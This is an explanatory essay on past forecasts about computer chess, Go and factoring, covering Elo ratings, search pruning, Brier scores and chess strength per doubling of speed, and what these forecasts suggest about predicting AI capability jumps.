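# Failed forecasts about brute-force computation and what they teach about predicting AI capability jumps

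## Brute force, playing strength and forecasts that can be scored

Since about 1950, scientists, chess masters and journalists have tried to predict what computers would be able to do once they became fast enough. The predictions were first about chess, then the board game Go, and more recently language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Many were wrong. Some forecasters predicted victories over human champions that came thirty years later than they expected, and others thought a victory was far off when it was only a year or two away. This record is useful today because AI companies and governments have to guess when AI systems will become able to do serious harm, which partly means predicting, as earlier forecasters did, what more computation will make possible and how soon.

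Judging the old forecasts fairly takes some vocabulary, and most of it comes from chess.

### How a program looks ahead

A game tree starts from a chess position and branches for every legal move, then for every legal reply, and so on. A ply is one move by one player, so a White move and Black's answer make two plies. Chess players often count that pair as one "move", which causes confusion in the older literature. The branching factor is the average number of legal moves available at each turn. The American mathematician Claude Shannon put it at about 30 for chess in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950).

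A tree with a branching factor of b has roughly bⁿ positions at a depth of n plies, so each extra ply multiplies the work by b. Shannon's example, a search of three moves for each side, or six plies, covers about a billion positions. A machine that evaluated one position every microsecond, which he thought very optimistic for 1950, would need more than 16 minutes to choose a move.

No program can follow such a tree to the end of the game, so it has to stop somewhere and estimate who is winning, using a rule called an evaluation function. Shannon's sample function gave a queen 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. It took off half a point for each badly placed pawn and added a tenth of a point for each legal move. The value of a position was White's total minus Black's.

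To choose a move, the program works backwards from the positions where its search stopped. In Shannon's illustration, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. Black will pick the reply that is worst for White, so White's three moves lead to scores of +1, −7 and −6. White therefore plays the first of these, which has the highest score. Deeper searches repeat this step, taking the minimum score at Black's turns and the maximum at White's, which is why programmers call the procedure minimax.

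Shannon then separated two ways of building the tree. His type A program examines every legal continuation to a fixed depth, an approach later called full-width search. He thought it would be slow and weak, partly because it stops at an arbitrary point. If the last ply is White's queen capturing Black's queen, the program counts White as a queen ahead, even though Black recaptures on the next ply. His type B program follows forcing lines until the position is quiet and explores only moves that pass some test of promise. This approach, called selective search, was modelled on how people play. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked chess masters to think aloud over a position, and in the experiment Shannon described, the master looked at 16 lines of play and 44 positions.

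Shannon preferred type B. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*, it was the more popular design until the 1970s, when faster machines and better algorithms made type A programs stronger. The most important of those algorithms, alpha-beta search, stops examining Black's replies to a White move once it finds one that refutes the move. Skipping the rest never changes the move the program picks, so a program with alpha-beta is still a full-width program. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, writes that a typical position has 30 to 40 legal moves and that ideal alpha-beta cutoffs reduce the effective branching factor to about 6, roughly the square root of the number of legal moves.

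### Two meanings of "brute force"

In its narrow sense, brute force means type A search, which examines every legal continuation to a fixed depth and judges the end positions by a simple rule. The Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge* uses the phrase in nearly this sense, in contrast to programs that tried to recognise patterns and form plans as people do. Its example is Belle, a machine that Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built at Bell Laboratories, with special circuits that examined 160,000 positions per second. In 1982 Belle, which cost $17,000, beat a program running on a $10 million supercomputer.

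In its wide sense, "brute force" means any general method, including learning, whose results improve mainly through added computation. A clearer name for this is scaled computation. In *The Bitter Lesson*, the AI researcher Rich Sutton (2019) argued that over 70 years the most effective AI methods had been general ones that could use ever more computation, and he named two families, search and learning. In learning, the program adjusts its own internal numbers using data or practice games, whereas Shannon had set them by hand. Sutton used "brute force" only when reporting the complaints of chess researchers who had lost to search. But when the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen summarised the essay, he described both search and learning as "brute force computation", and many people now use the term this way.

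Shannon's usage in 1950 matched neither of these, so the term's meaning was already unsettled. He complained that even his selective type B design seemed to rely too much on "brute force" calculation because it lacked a master's stock of familiar situations.

The claim that brute force will never master Go can refer to full-width search, which examines every legal continuation to a fixed depth, or to scaled computation in general. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) explains that AlphaGo, the program from the AI company DeepMind that mastered Go, used one neural network to suggest moves and another to evaluate positions. Because it did not use full-width search, AlphaGo disproved only the broader claim about scaled computation. An argument that starts from the hopelessness of full-width search and concludes that computers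 are hopeless confuses the two meanings, and the mistake is easy to miss when both are called "brute force".

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion, typically examined 20 to 40 billion positions before a move, but it also searched selected lines much deeper than the rest and had a fairly elaborate evaluation function. Admirers of brute force make the opposite mistake when they cite it as a triumph of pure calculation. Its victory is good evidence for scaled computation and somewhat weaker evidence for brute force in the narrow sense of searching all lines equally with a simple evaluation function.

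### Measuring playing strength

Chess has an unusually good yardstick for progress. Arpad Elo, a physics professor in Wisconsin, designed a rating system that the US Chess Federation has used since 1960 and the World Chess Federation since 1970. Its central idea, as Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, put it, is that differences in rating "may be converted into scoring or winning probabilities". If one player's rating is d points above the other's, the formula now in common use is

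expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. For d = 200 the power of ten is 10^(−0.5), or about 0.316, and 1/1.316 is about 0.76. Over a hundred games the stronger player should collect about 76 points. That could mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins and 48 draws, so an expected score is not quite a probability of winning.

A little rearranging shows what kind of scale this is. Write E for the expected score. Then

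E / (1 − E) = 10^(d/400), and so d = 400 × log₁₀(E / (1 − E)).

The fraction E/(1 − E) is the odds, and its logarithm is the log-odds. A rating difference is therefore the log-odds of scoring, multiplied by a constant. Every 400 points of difference multiplies the odds by ten, and every 200 points by about 3.2. *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) gives the general form, in which the log-odds of a win equal the difference between two strengths. Researchers now use the same arithmetic outside chess, as in *ArtifactArena* (2026), which rates things that AI models have built.

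This has a consequence for anyone watching progress from the stands. Suppose a program improves steadily while its human opponent stays the same.

| Program's rating minus opponent's | Expected score |
|---|---|
| −800 | 0.01 |
| −400 | 0.09 |
| −200 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| +200 | 0.76 |
| +400 | 0.91 |

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) found that chess programs gained an average of 37.6 Elo points a year between 1957 and 2019. At that pace, a program needs more than ten years to raise its expected score against a fixed opponent from 1% to 9%, and about as long again to go from 9% to 50%. Steady growth in rating therefore looks like a decade of little progress followed by a decade of rapid progress to someone who tracks only the score.

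Elo first used the normal (bell) curve, and the formula above came later as an easy approximation to it, according to *Score-Driven Rating System for Sports* (2026). Regan notes that players with a 200-point advantage score a little under 75%, slightly less than the theory predicts. A more important limit for comparing people with machines is that only rating differences carry meaning. Adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would change no prediction, so a list of computers that play only each other needs some outside link before we can compare its ratings with human ones. On the human scale, 2200 marks a master and 2500 a grandmaster, and only eleven people had reached 2800 when Regan wrote.

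### What makes a forecast scoreable

A forecast can be scored if it specifies an event, a date and a probability, such as "a 60% chance that by the end of 1998 a computer wins a match against the reigning world champion at tournament speed." Nobody can mark a vague forecast like "Computers will soon play excellent chess" right or wrong.

A forecast is hard to score if it words the event loosely. On 10 February 1996 Deep Blue won the opening game of its match against the champion, Garry Kasparov, but Kasparov lost no other game and won the match, as EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess* recounts. A forecast that a computer would "beat the champion" by the end of 1996 could therefore have been judged right or wrong, depending on whether it meant a game or a match. Thompson and colleagues give 1996 as the year Deep Blue beat Kasparov, which is true only of that one game. David Levy, a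 chess master, was more careful in 1968 when he bet that no computer would defeat him in a match by 1978. His bet specified an event and a date and lacked only a probability, though a bet at stated odds comes close to supplying one.

Forecasters who are unsure of the date often give a median, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. A group's median forecast is the middle answer when the answers are put in order. It is hard to judge how wrong a forecaster was from the median alone. For example, two people in 1990 might both name 2015 as their median year for a computer to become chess champion, while one gives a 30% chance of it happening by 2000 and the other gives 1%. It happened in 1997, which counts against the second person's forecast far more than the first's.

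Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of a hundred events, about seventy of them should occur. Checking calibration takes many forecasts, and a single surprise is weak evidence of poor calibration unless the forecaster had called the event practically impossible.

The usual way to put a number on accuracy is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. Write 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtract that from the stated probability, square the difference, and average over all the forecasts. Lower is better. Take two events, of which the first happens and the second does not:

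- Anna says 90% and 20%: ((0.9 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)²) / 2 = 0.025.
- Ben says 50% and 50%: ((0.5 − 1)² + (0.5 − 0)²) / 2 = 0.25.

Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily. It also gives forecasters no reason to state a probability other than the one they believe. A person who believes the chance is p but states q expects a score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is lowest, and therefore best, when q equals p.

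Most of the famous predictions about chess and Go came without probabilities, so no one can compute a Brier score for them. We can still judge them by how many years off they were and by the reasoning behind the date, but "in ten years" may have been a firm conviction or a casual guess.

### Three things people call a capability jump

People say that AI has "jumped" when quite different things have happened.

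One kind of capability jump is a sudden rise in a measured score. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, measures such a jump by the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines this measure, and its *Historic trends in chess AI* applies it to a Swedish list that rates chess programs by playing them against each other on standard hardware. The group found no jump of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018. The largest, in 2008, was worth about four years, and part of it came from the testers moving to a faster computer.

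Whether a score jumps also depends on the scale, as the Elo table shows, and the same is true of language model tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, modelled a system's test score as an S-shaped function of its ability minus the test's difficulty, much like the expected score in Elo. At the flat ends of the curve, large differences in ability barely change the score. They point out that OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable.

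Whether a machine reaches a milestone early depends on what forecasters expected as well as on the machine's progress. When AlphaGo first beat a professional player, Silver and colleagues described the feat as "previously thought to be at least a decade away". A milestone can be early in this sense even if the underlying measurements rose smoothly, provided that few people were following them or that forecasters extrapolated them incorrectly.

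After decades of ordinary progress, a machine can also suddenly cross a threshold that matters in practice, such as beating every human, without a jump in the score. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that chess programs took about 49 years to get from beginner to superhuman level. Deep Blue crossed the threshold in one week in 1997 and made headlines around the world, but the Swedish list shows nothing unusual for that year. The list is imperfect evidence here because Deep Blue was a custom machine and never appeared on it.

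### The outcomes

The forecasts about chess and Go can be checked against these results. *Deep Blue defeats Garry Kasparov in chess match* (HISTORY.com editors, 2009) dates the deciding game to 11 May 1997.

| Date | Match | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 1997 | Deep Blue v. Garry Kasparov, world chess champion | 3½–2½ |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo v. Fan Hui, European Go champion | 5–0 |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo v. Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world Go titles | 4–1 |
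| May 2017 | AlphaGo v. Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked Go player | 3–0 |

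## Why huge numbers of possibilities were mistaken for limits

Much of the old pessimism about computer Go came from one argument about numbers. Written out in steps, it runs like this:

1. Go has far more possible continuations than any computer could examine.
2. A computer plays by examining continuations.
3. So no computer can master Go.

Nobody disputes the numbers. The trouble lies in the idea that a computer has to examine all those continuations before it can play well.

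### The argument in 1997

The best-known example is The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997), which appeared eleven weeks after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. The newspaper explained that a player has about 35 legal moves per turn in chess and about 200 in Go, so four plies lead to about 1.5 million positions in chess and 1.6 billion in Go. To look fourteen plies ahead in Go, even a program that skipped most of the tree would have to examine ten thousand trillion positions. At Deep Blue's speed of 200 million positions per second, choosing one move would take a year and a half. Piet Hut, an astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and a fan of the game, told the paper that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer".

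The newspaper's own figures imply a much earlier date. Deep Blue took up to about three minutes per move. Cutting a year and a half to three minutes requires a speed-up of about 260,000 times, or 18 doublings. If computers double in speed every two years, that would take 36 years, until 2033.

Hut's stated reason was instead that a reasonably intelligent person could beat every existing program after a few months of study. The newspaper added that nobody knew how to write a good evaluation function for Go, where a single stone can reverse who is surrounding whom. These were real obstacles, but neither showed how long it would take to overcome them. A hundred years was a guess at how long people would need to find a better method, and the size of the game tree has no bearing on that.

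AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than 19 years later. "I was way off, clearly, with my prediction," Hut wrote when the same reporter asked for his reaction in The New York Times' *To Beat Go Champion, Google's Program Needed a Human Army* (2016). Other forecasters had already been predicting a wait of much less than a century. Jon Diamond, the president of the British Go Association, told Smithsonian magazine's *Google's New AI Can Beat Human Champions at the Game of Go* that he had expected such a result five to ten years later than it came. The number of possible Go positions had not changed since 1997, but the programs had become much stronger.

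DeCoste made a more careful version of the argument in *The Future of Chess-Playing Technologies*, a paper for a 1997 workshop of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. He wrote that many researchers had moved on to Go, whose "sheer complexity seems certain to protect it" from brute-force approaches. He meant search in the style of Deep Blue, which AlphaGo did not use, so his remark about Go held up. He also thought machine learning was perhaps the best hope for near-term progress in computer chess. But he was wrong to doubt that Deep Blue's approach would be enough to beat Kasparov, whom it defeated shortly afterward.

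Google's *AlphaGo* (2016), the post that announced the program's victory over a professional, makes the same narrow claim, that search trees over all possible sequences of moves "don't have a chance in Go".

### How pruning shrinks the tree

The raw number of continuations also overstates how much work a program must do when it does rely on search. Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's builders, argued in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007) that Deep Blue's approach could work for Go too. He calculated that with 38 choices at each turn, a search of 12 plies has 38^12, or about 10^19, lines to examine, which would have taken Deep Blue about 1,400 years. Alpha-beta pruning reduces the number to about 4 billion, which would have taken it about 20 seconds.

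To show that a move is good for White, a program has to check every Black reply, but after each reply it needs only one good answer for White. Every second ply therefore contributes a factor of 1 instead of 38. Over twelve plies, 38 × 38 × 38 × 38 … shrinks to 38 × 1 × 38 × 1 …, which is 38^6, or about 3 billion, the square root of the full number. A program gets close to this figure only if it tends to look at the best moves first, and real programs examine somewhat more positions.

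Null-move pruning cuts more of the search but risks errors. The program skips a turn for the side to move, so the opponent moves twice in a row, and then runs a shallower search than usual. If the position still looks good for the side that passed, the program stops there, on the assumption that a real move would be at least as good. This sometimes fails in chess, because in some positions every legal move does harm and passing would be better. The risk is smaller in Go, where players are allowed to pass. When the shallower searches also use null-move pruning, the branching factor seems to fall to about the fourth root of the number of moves.

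| Lines to examine at 12 plies | Chess, 38 choices | Go, 200 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Every line | 9 × 10^18 | 4 × 10^27 |
| Alpha-beta at its best | 3 billion | 64 trillion |
| With repeated null-move pruning | 55,000 | 8 million |

On these figures, Go with both kinds of pruning is a smaller search than chess with alpha-beta alone.

The New York Times estimate of a year and a half shrinks in the same way. Its figure of ten thousand trillion positions is roughly 200^7, so the newspaper had already allowed for alpha-beta. Null-move pruning would reduce that to about 110 million positions, which Deep Blue could search in half a second. The technique was already known, since DeCoste cites experiments with it from 1990. However, the fourth-root figure comes from chess, and Hsu assumed that it would carry over to Go.

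A program that searched this deeply would still have played Go badly, because it could not judge the positions it reached. Hsu estimated that deciding whether one group of stones would survive might require examining a thousand to a million further positions, and a game may have more than ten such groups, each affecting its neighbours. Evaluating positions was harder than searching through them, and the number of possible continuations does not measure that difficulty.

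### Solving a game and winning it

Go does have too many positions for anyone to solve it by listing them all. *Two-Player Perfect Information Games* (Tsan-sheng Hsu, 2015) puts the limit for complete enumeration at about 10^11 positions in 1994 and about 10^13 since 2007. Go has about 10^172. A computer a million times faster would raise the limit only to about 10^19.

A game can be solved without listing every position. Researchers call a game weakly solved when they have a strategy that gets the best possible result from the starting position, whatever the opponent does. Checkers has about 10^21 positions, a hundred million times the limit for listing them all, and researchers proved in 2007 that perfect play leads to a draw. Go-Moku, or five in a row on a 15 × 15 board, has about 10^105 positions, far more than chess, and L. V. Allis weakly solved it in 1995. His program concentrated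 on threats to complete a row. Each threat leaves the opponent very few sensible replies, so the program could follow long chains of threats and ignore nearly everything else.

In 1949, John Nash proved, without examining any positions, that the first player can always force a win in the board game Hex. A game of Hex always has exactly one winner, and an extra stone never hurts the player who owns it. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. Then the first player could put a stone anywhere, follow that strategy from then on, and win as well, which is a contradiction. The proof doesn't show which moves to play, but it holds for boards of any size.

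Beating people at a game is easier than solving it, because a program only has to make fewer or smaller mistakes than its opponent. People play well without examining every position, and the chess master in de Groot's experiment looked at only 44. If the size of the game tree ruled out strong play, it would rule it out for humans too, so every Go professional was evidence that some method works with far fewer positions. The number of possible positions is not evidence that only a human brain could use that method, though that may be true.

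### Did bigger games take longer?

Tsan-sheng Hsu lists two sizes for each game. The state-space size is the number of legal positions. The game-tree size is the number of positions in the search needed to work out the result under perfect play. It can be much larger because players can reach the same position by many routes.

| Game | State space | Game tree | Year programs surpassed people |
|---|---|---|---|
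| Checkers | 10^21 | 10^31 | 1994 |
| Othello | 10^28 | 10^58 | 1997 |
| Chess | 10^46 | 10^123 | 1997 |
| Shogi | 10^71 | 10^226 | after 2012 |
| Go | 10^172 | 10^360 | 2016 |

The year the program Chinook took the checkers title comes from a press article quoted in a MetaFilter discussion, *the machinery that was built up for computer chess is pretty useless* (2014). Shogi, or Japanese chess, has no equally clear date. A program had beaten a 68-year-old former champion by 2012, but Hsu still described the game as "in progress" in October 2015.

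Computers beat the best human players at checkers first, then at Othello and chess, and last at shogi and Go, which fits the order of the games' sizes fairly well. If size were irrelevant, the five games would fall into those groups by chance about one time in thirty. This is some evidence that size roughly predicts the order, but positions in larger games also tend to be harder to evaluate, which may be the real cause.

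The gaps between the dates do not match the differences in the number of possible positions. Chess has 10^18 times as many positions as Othello, yet computers beat the world champions at both games in the same year. Chinese chess has only about a hundred times as many positions as chess, but Hsu still listed it as unfinished 18 years after Deep Blue's win. An organiser of a games event told Science News (1997) that ten years earlier no computer had been close to championship level in any of the event's games, and that computers now had an advantage in several.

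In 1997, a forecaster could have used these sizes to calculate very different dates for when programs would master Go, and the sizes alone give no reason to prefer one date to another. Between checkers in 1994 and chess in 1997, the largest state space that programs had mastered grew by 25 powers of ten. Go's state space is another 126 powers of ten larger than that of chess, which at that rate gives 2012. The same calculation with game trees gives 2005. Assuming instead that computing speed must grow in proportion to the number of positions, and that it doubles every two years, gives about 2830.

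Predicting playing strength game by game worked better. In 1990 Allis and two colleagues correctly forecast that by 2000 computers would be better than any human at checkers, equal to the world champion at chess and still at amateur level in full-sized Go.

### Factoring and the 40 quadrillion years

People have made the same mistake outside games, by working out how long a task would take with the best known method and treating the answer as a fact about the task rather than the method.

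Gardner's August 1977 *Scientific American* column, *A new kind of cipher*, introduced the public to RSA. The cipher uses a public number that is the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who can factor it can read the messages. Ronald Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, estimated that factoring such a number with 125 or 126 digits would take about 40 quadrillion years with the best algorithm and fastest computers then available. The inventors offered $100 to the first person to decode a message protected by a 129-digit number. They admitted they could not prove that no faster method existed, but they thought it extremely unlikely that anyone would find one.

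In *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*, Atkins, Graff and colleagues describe factoring the number in April 1994, after less than 220 days of collecting data with about 600 volunteers and 1,600 computers. They also tried to reconstruct Rivest's estimate. At a billion multiplications per second, 40 quadrillion years comes to 1.3 × 10^33 multiplications. Pollard's rho method, probably the fastest with a published analysis in 1977, would have needed about a tenth of that, so Rivest may have miscounted the zeros, though he could not remember. A newer technique, the elliptic curve method, would probably have taken two months on the same imaginary machine, which is 240 quadrillion times faster than the estimate, with all of the gain coming from better mathematics.

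Instead of trying possible factors, the team used the quadratic sieve, which looks for two numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by the target. For example, 10² and 3² both leave 9 when divided by 91. So 91 divides 10² − 3², which equals (10 − 3)(10 + 3), or 7 × 13, and 7 and 13 are the factors of 91.

Short-range forecasts that stuck to one method were quite accurate. Factoring researchers measure work in mips years. One mips year is the work a computer does in a year at a million instructions per second. From a 116-digit factorization, they predicted that 120 digits would take 950 mips years, and it took 825. Extrapolating further to 129 digits gives 4,200 mips years, and the actual figure was between 4,000 and 6,000.

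Long-range forecasts did badly even without Rivest's extra zero. The mathematician Richard Guy wrote in 1976 that he would be surprised if anyone regularly factored 80-digit numbers of no special form before the end of the century. *Factoring method chronology* places the factoring of a hard 100-digit number between 1988 and 1991. John D. Cook, in *Looking back at Martin Gardner's RSA article*, notes that RSA's inventors staked only $100 on their estimate that factoring a 129-digit number would take quadrillions of years, and that in 2015 a programmer factored it in 47 minutes on rented cloud computers.

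On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu factored a 260-digit number, breaking the 250-digit record that had stood since February 2020 (Gudipati, 2026, *50286...78379 (130-digits)*). Sixteen days later, Weis factored a 270-digit number with Claude, Anthropic's AI model (Weis, 2026, *RSA-896*). This time the gain came from using Claude to adapt existing software to graphics processors, not from a new algorithm, and the job took ten days and about 30 processor-years (Eisele, 2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*). The 2048-bit numbers that protect much of today's internet traffic have more than twice as many digits, and Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, considers them still out of reach for any non-quantum computer.

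### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 AI overturned a limit that researchers had stated much more carefully. 3-SAT is the problem of finding out whether n on-off switches can be set to satisfy every rule in a list. Each rule names three switches and a setting for each, and at least one of the three must have the setting given. Trying every arrangement of the switches takes 2^n steps, about a thousand for ten switches and more than the number of atoms in the observable universe for a few hundred.

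Researchers had found algorithms that skip many arrangements, but their running time still grew exponentially. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that this would be true of every algorithm. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis holds that, for some fixed number c above zero, the hardest cases of 3-SAT with n variables take at least 2^(cn) steps.

OpenAI published an AI-discovered algorithm that refutes the hypothesis on 26 October 2026. A day later, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) presented another, found by a Claude model, that runs in 2^o(n) steps, meaning the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. Both companies verified their results with Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. Impagliazzo and Paturi themselves examined OpenAI's proof with the computer scientist Ryan Williams, according to 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*,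 a report in *China Science Daily*.

The main evidence for the hypothesis had been that nobody could find a faster algorithm. Rivest's confidence in 1977 had a similar basis, but complexity theorists openly called their assumption a hypothesis and kept track of which results depended on it. Those results have now lost their support, though some may still be true for other reasons.

OpenAI's algorithm doesn't make anything faster in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses (the rules in the switch puzzle). No computer could store an input that large.

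### Limits that still hold

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, also has proven limits that do not depend on the hypothesis. The time hierarchy theorem of 1965 implies that some problems need exponential time. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that chess on an n × n board is one of them, because the time needed to work out who wins from a given position grows exponentially with n.

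No one knows whether 3-SAT has an algorithm whose running time grows only as a fixed power of n. This question is one form of the P versus NP problem, and most complexity theorists expect the answer to be no. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the October result does not settle it. An algorithm can be faster than exponential and still slower than every fixed power of n.

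Theorems of this kind usually concern exact answers to the hardest cases as the problem grows without limit. A chess program plays on an 8 × 8 board against an opponent who also makes mistakes, so the result about n × n boards does not limit its rating.

Some limits do hold whatever method anyone invents. Gardner's column describes the one-time pad, a cipher whose key is random, as long as the message and never reused. The ciphertext fits every message of the right length equally well, so an eavesdropper without the key can't tell which one is real, even with a faster computer or a cleverer algorithm.

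## Predicting chess strength from computing speed

In chess, forecasters had better evidence than the number of possible positions. They could measure how much stronger a program became on a faster computer, and then assume that computers would keep getting faster. This is trend extrapolation, or forecasting by continuing a measured past trend. The sum is short:

years to wait = rating gap ÷ (points gained per doubling of speed × doublings per year)

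Suppose a program is 400 rating points below the world champion, gains 80 points each time its speed doubles, and moves to a computer twice as fast every two years. It needs five doublings to catch up, which take ten years. Forecasters disagreed mostly about the number of points gained per doubling.

### The first estimates

In 1978, James Gillogly and Monroe Newborn independently published the first attempts to relate playing strength to computing power, according to *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000). Newborn compared the number of positions that different programs searched in three minutes, the average time for a tournament move, with their tournament results. His rule of thumb was that doubling the speed of a brute-force program adds 100 rating points. *CHESS x.x Chess Program* (Wall, 2020) gives the same figure in an account of computer chess in 1975.

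Comparing different programs is risky, because the ones on the fastest computers may also have the best software. Moving one program to a faster machine is a better test. David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University did this in 1976 with Chess 4.5. The program's rating was under 1600, which put it in Class C of the US Chess Federation's system of 200-point classes. Running on a large Control Data computer, it entered the Class B section of a Californian tournament and won all five games against opponents rated between 1693 and 1784. The result surprised Slate and Atkin. A player rated 1600 would win all five games about once in 350 attempts.

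The next version, Chess 4.6, ran on the Cyber 176 supercomputer. *HITECH Becomes First Computer Senior Master* (1988), an article by the team behind a later chess machine, puts the early versions at about 1600 and Chess 4.6 at about 1900, which is Class A. At Newborn's rate, a 300-point gain would require a machine eight times as fast. But the faster hardware doesn't account for the whole gain, because Slate and Atkin were also improving the program. Wall mentions that Chess 4.5 had gained a table for storing positions it had already analysed.

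Weaker programs gained even more from extra computation. Gillogly (1981), in *Limitations of brute-force programs*, recalled that his program TECH, a Class D player, gained about 80 rating points when it had 150 minutes for 50 moves instead of 120, and another 80 when it had 180. That is roughly 270 points per doubling of thinking time. He expected smaller gains for programs a few rating classes higher.

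### Belle against itself

Ken Thompson tested the effect of search depth alone by having Belle, the chess machine he had built with Joe Condon, play against itself with each side searching to a different depth.

In the first experiment, which he published in 1982, one copy of Belle searched one ply deeper than the other. There were five matches of 20 games, from 4 plies against 3 up to 8 against 7. The 3-ply version scored 4 points out of 20 against the 4-ply version, which in turn scored 5½ against the 5-ply version. The Elo formula converts these two results into rating differences:

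400 × log₁₀(16 / 4) ≈ 241 points

400 × log₁₀(14.5 / 5.5) ≈ 168 points

Over all five matches, an extra ply was worth an average of 246 points. Condon and Thompson's second experiment covered depths from 4 to 9 plies and matched every version against every other, for a total of 300 games. The average fell to 217 points per ply, with signs that the gains were shrinking at greater depths. Heinz says the gains started to shrink at 6 plies, and Regan says 7.

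Condon and Thompson assumed that each extra ply multiplied the work by 5.5, which is about 2.5 doublings. On that assumption, the first experiment gives 100 points per doubling, the same as Newborn's rule, and the second gives 88.

Other programmers repeated the experiment with their own programs. Some varied the search depth, and others the speed or thinking time.

| Year | Program | Games | Average gain |
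|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | TechMate | 6,882 | 156 per doubling |
| 1990 | Hitech | 1,056, including Lotech's | 195 per ply |
| 1990 | Lotech | as above | 232 per ply |
| 1994 | Zugzwang | 450 | 109 per doubling |
| 1996 | Phoenix | 120 | 228 per ply |
| 1997 | The Turk | 480 | 200 per ply |

Lotech was a copy of Hitech with much of its chess knowledge removed. It seems to have gained more strength from each extra ply of search than Hitech did, which would mean that the value of speed depends on the program.

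Most of the matches behind this agreement were very short. For the Belle match that gave 168 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 20 to about 430 points. Heinz estimated that detecting diminishing returns reliably takes at least 1,000 games per match. He then played 17,150 games with the commercial program Fritz 6, at depths from 5 to 12 plies. As depth increased, the version searching one ply deeper won less often and drew more often, while its share of losses stayed about the same. These results confirmed the diminishing returns that Thompson had played too few games to establish.

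### How the gains shrink

Modern programs show the same effect over a much wider range. Testers ran Houdini 3, a program from around 2013, at very low speeds and measured how much playing strength each doubling of speed added.

| Positions examined per move | Rating gain |
|---|---|
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 303 |
| 8,000 to 16,000 | 237 |
| 32,000 to 64,000 | 179 |
| 128,000 to 256,000 | 136 |
| 512,000 to 1,024,000 | 115 |
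| 2,048,000 to 4,096,000 | 79 |

A forecaster who had seen only the first three doublings, which added an average of 273 points each, would have predicted a gain of about 2,190 points from the next eight, but the program gained 1,100. In a similar test with Stockfish 8, a program from 2016, doubling the thinking time at the fastest time controls added only 14 points, though the test's 100 games were too few to measure such a small difference well.

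One reason is that chess allows draws. Regan argues that this puts a ceiling on ratings. If a program can draw one game in ten against any opponent, even a perfect one, it scores at least 5%. By the Elo formula, no opponent can then be rated more than about 510 points above it, however fast the opponent's computer.

Deeper search keeps changing a program's choice of move. In 1997 Robert Hyatt and Newborn tested the program Crafty on 347 positions and found that each extra ply from 9 to 14 changed its best move about 15 to 17% of the time. The later changes presumably had less effect on the result of the game.

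Shrinking gains can still be large enough for a computer to beat a world champion. In the early 1980s, some people thought the gains were about to stop. *John McCarthy and computer chess* (mclure, 1981), a post to an online discussion group, reported Thompson's view that brute force might have hit a "brick wall" and that a computer champion was 25 to 30 years away, or between 2006 and 2011.

Thompson's own measurements implied an earlier date. He later recalled calculating in the early 1980s that a program searching 12 or 13 plies would be world class. Belle searched about 8 plies at 160,000 positions per second. Each additional ply takes 5.5 times the work, so searching four or five more would require between 150 million and 800 million positions per second. If speed doubled every 18 months, a machine that fast would arrive between 1996 and 2000. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 with 200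 million positions per second. Thompson called his calculation rough, but it leads to a much more accurate date than the one he reportedly gave.

### Sixty years of chess programs

Self-play shows the effect of speed when the software stays the same. A study led by Neil Thompson of MIT (not Belle's Ken Thompson) instead compared different programs from 1957 to 2019. It used games against people for the years up to 2006 and the World Computer Chess Championship after that, when programs had become too strong for human opponents.

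Programs with ten times as much computing power had ratings 242 points higher on average, or about 73 points per doubling. Differences in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings. But hardware and software improved during the same years, so the correlation doesn't show that hardware caused 88% of the improvement and better software the other 12%, though the paper comes close to making that claim.

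Computing power in the data grew by 38% a year, or 0.46 doublings. Suppose that each doubling really adds only 40 points and that better software adds another 19 points a year. Ratings then rise by 37.6 points a year, the average that Thompson and colleagues found. A regression of rating on computing power would give 81 points per doubling and explain almost all the variation in ratings, so all the progress would appear to come from hardware even though half of it came from software.

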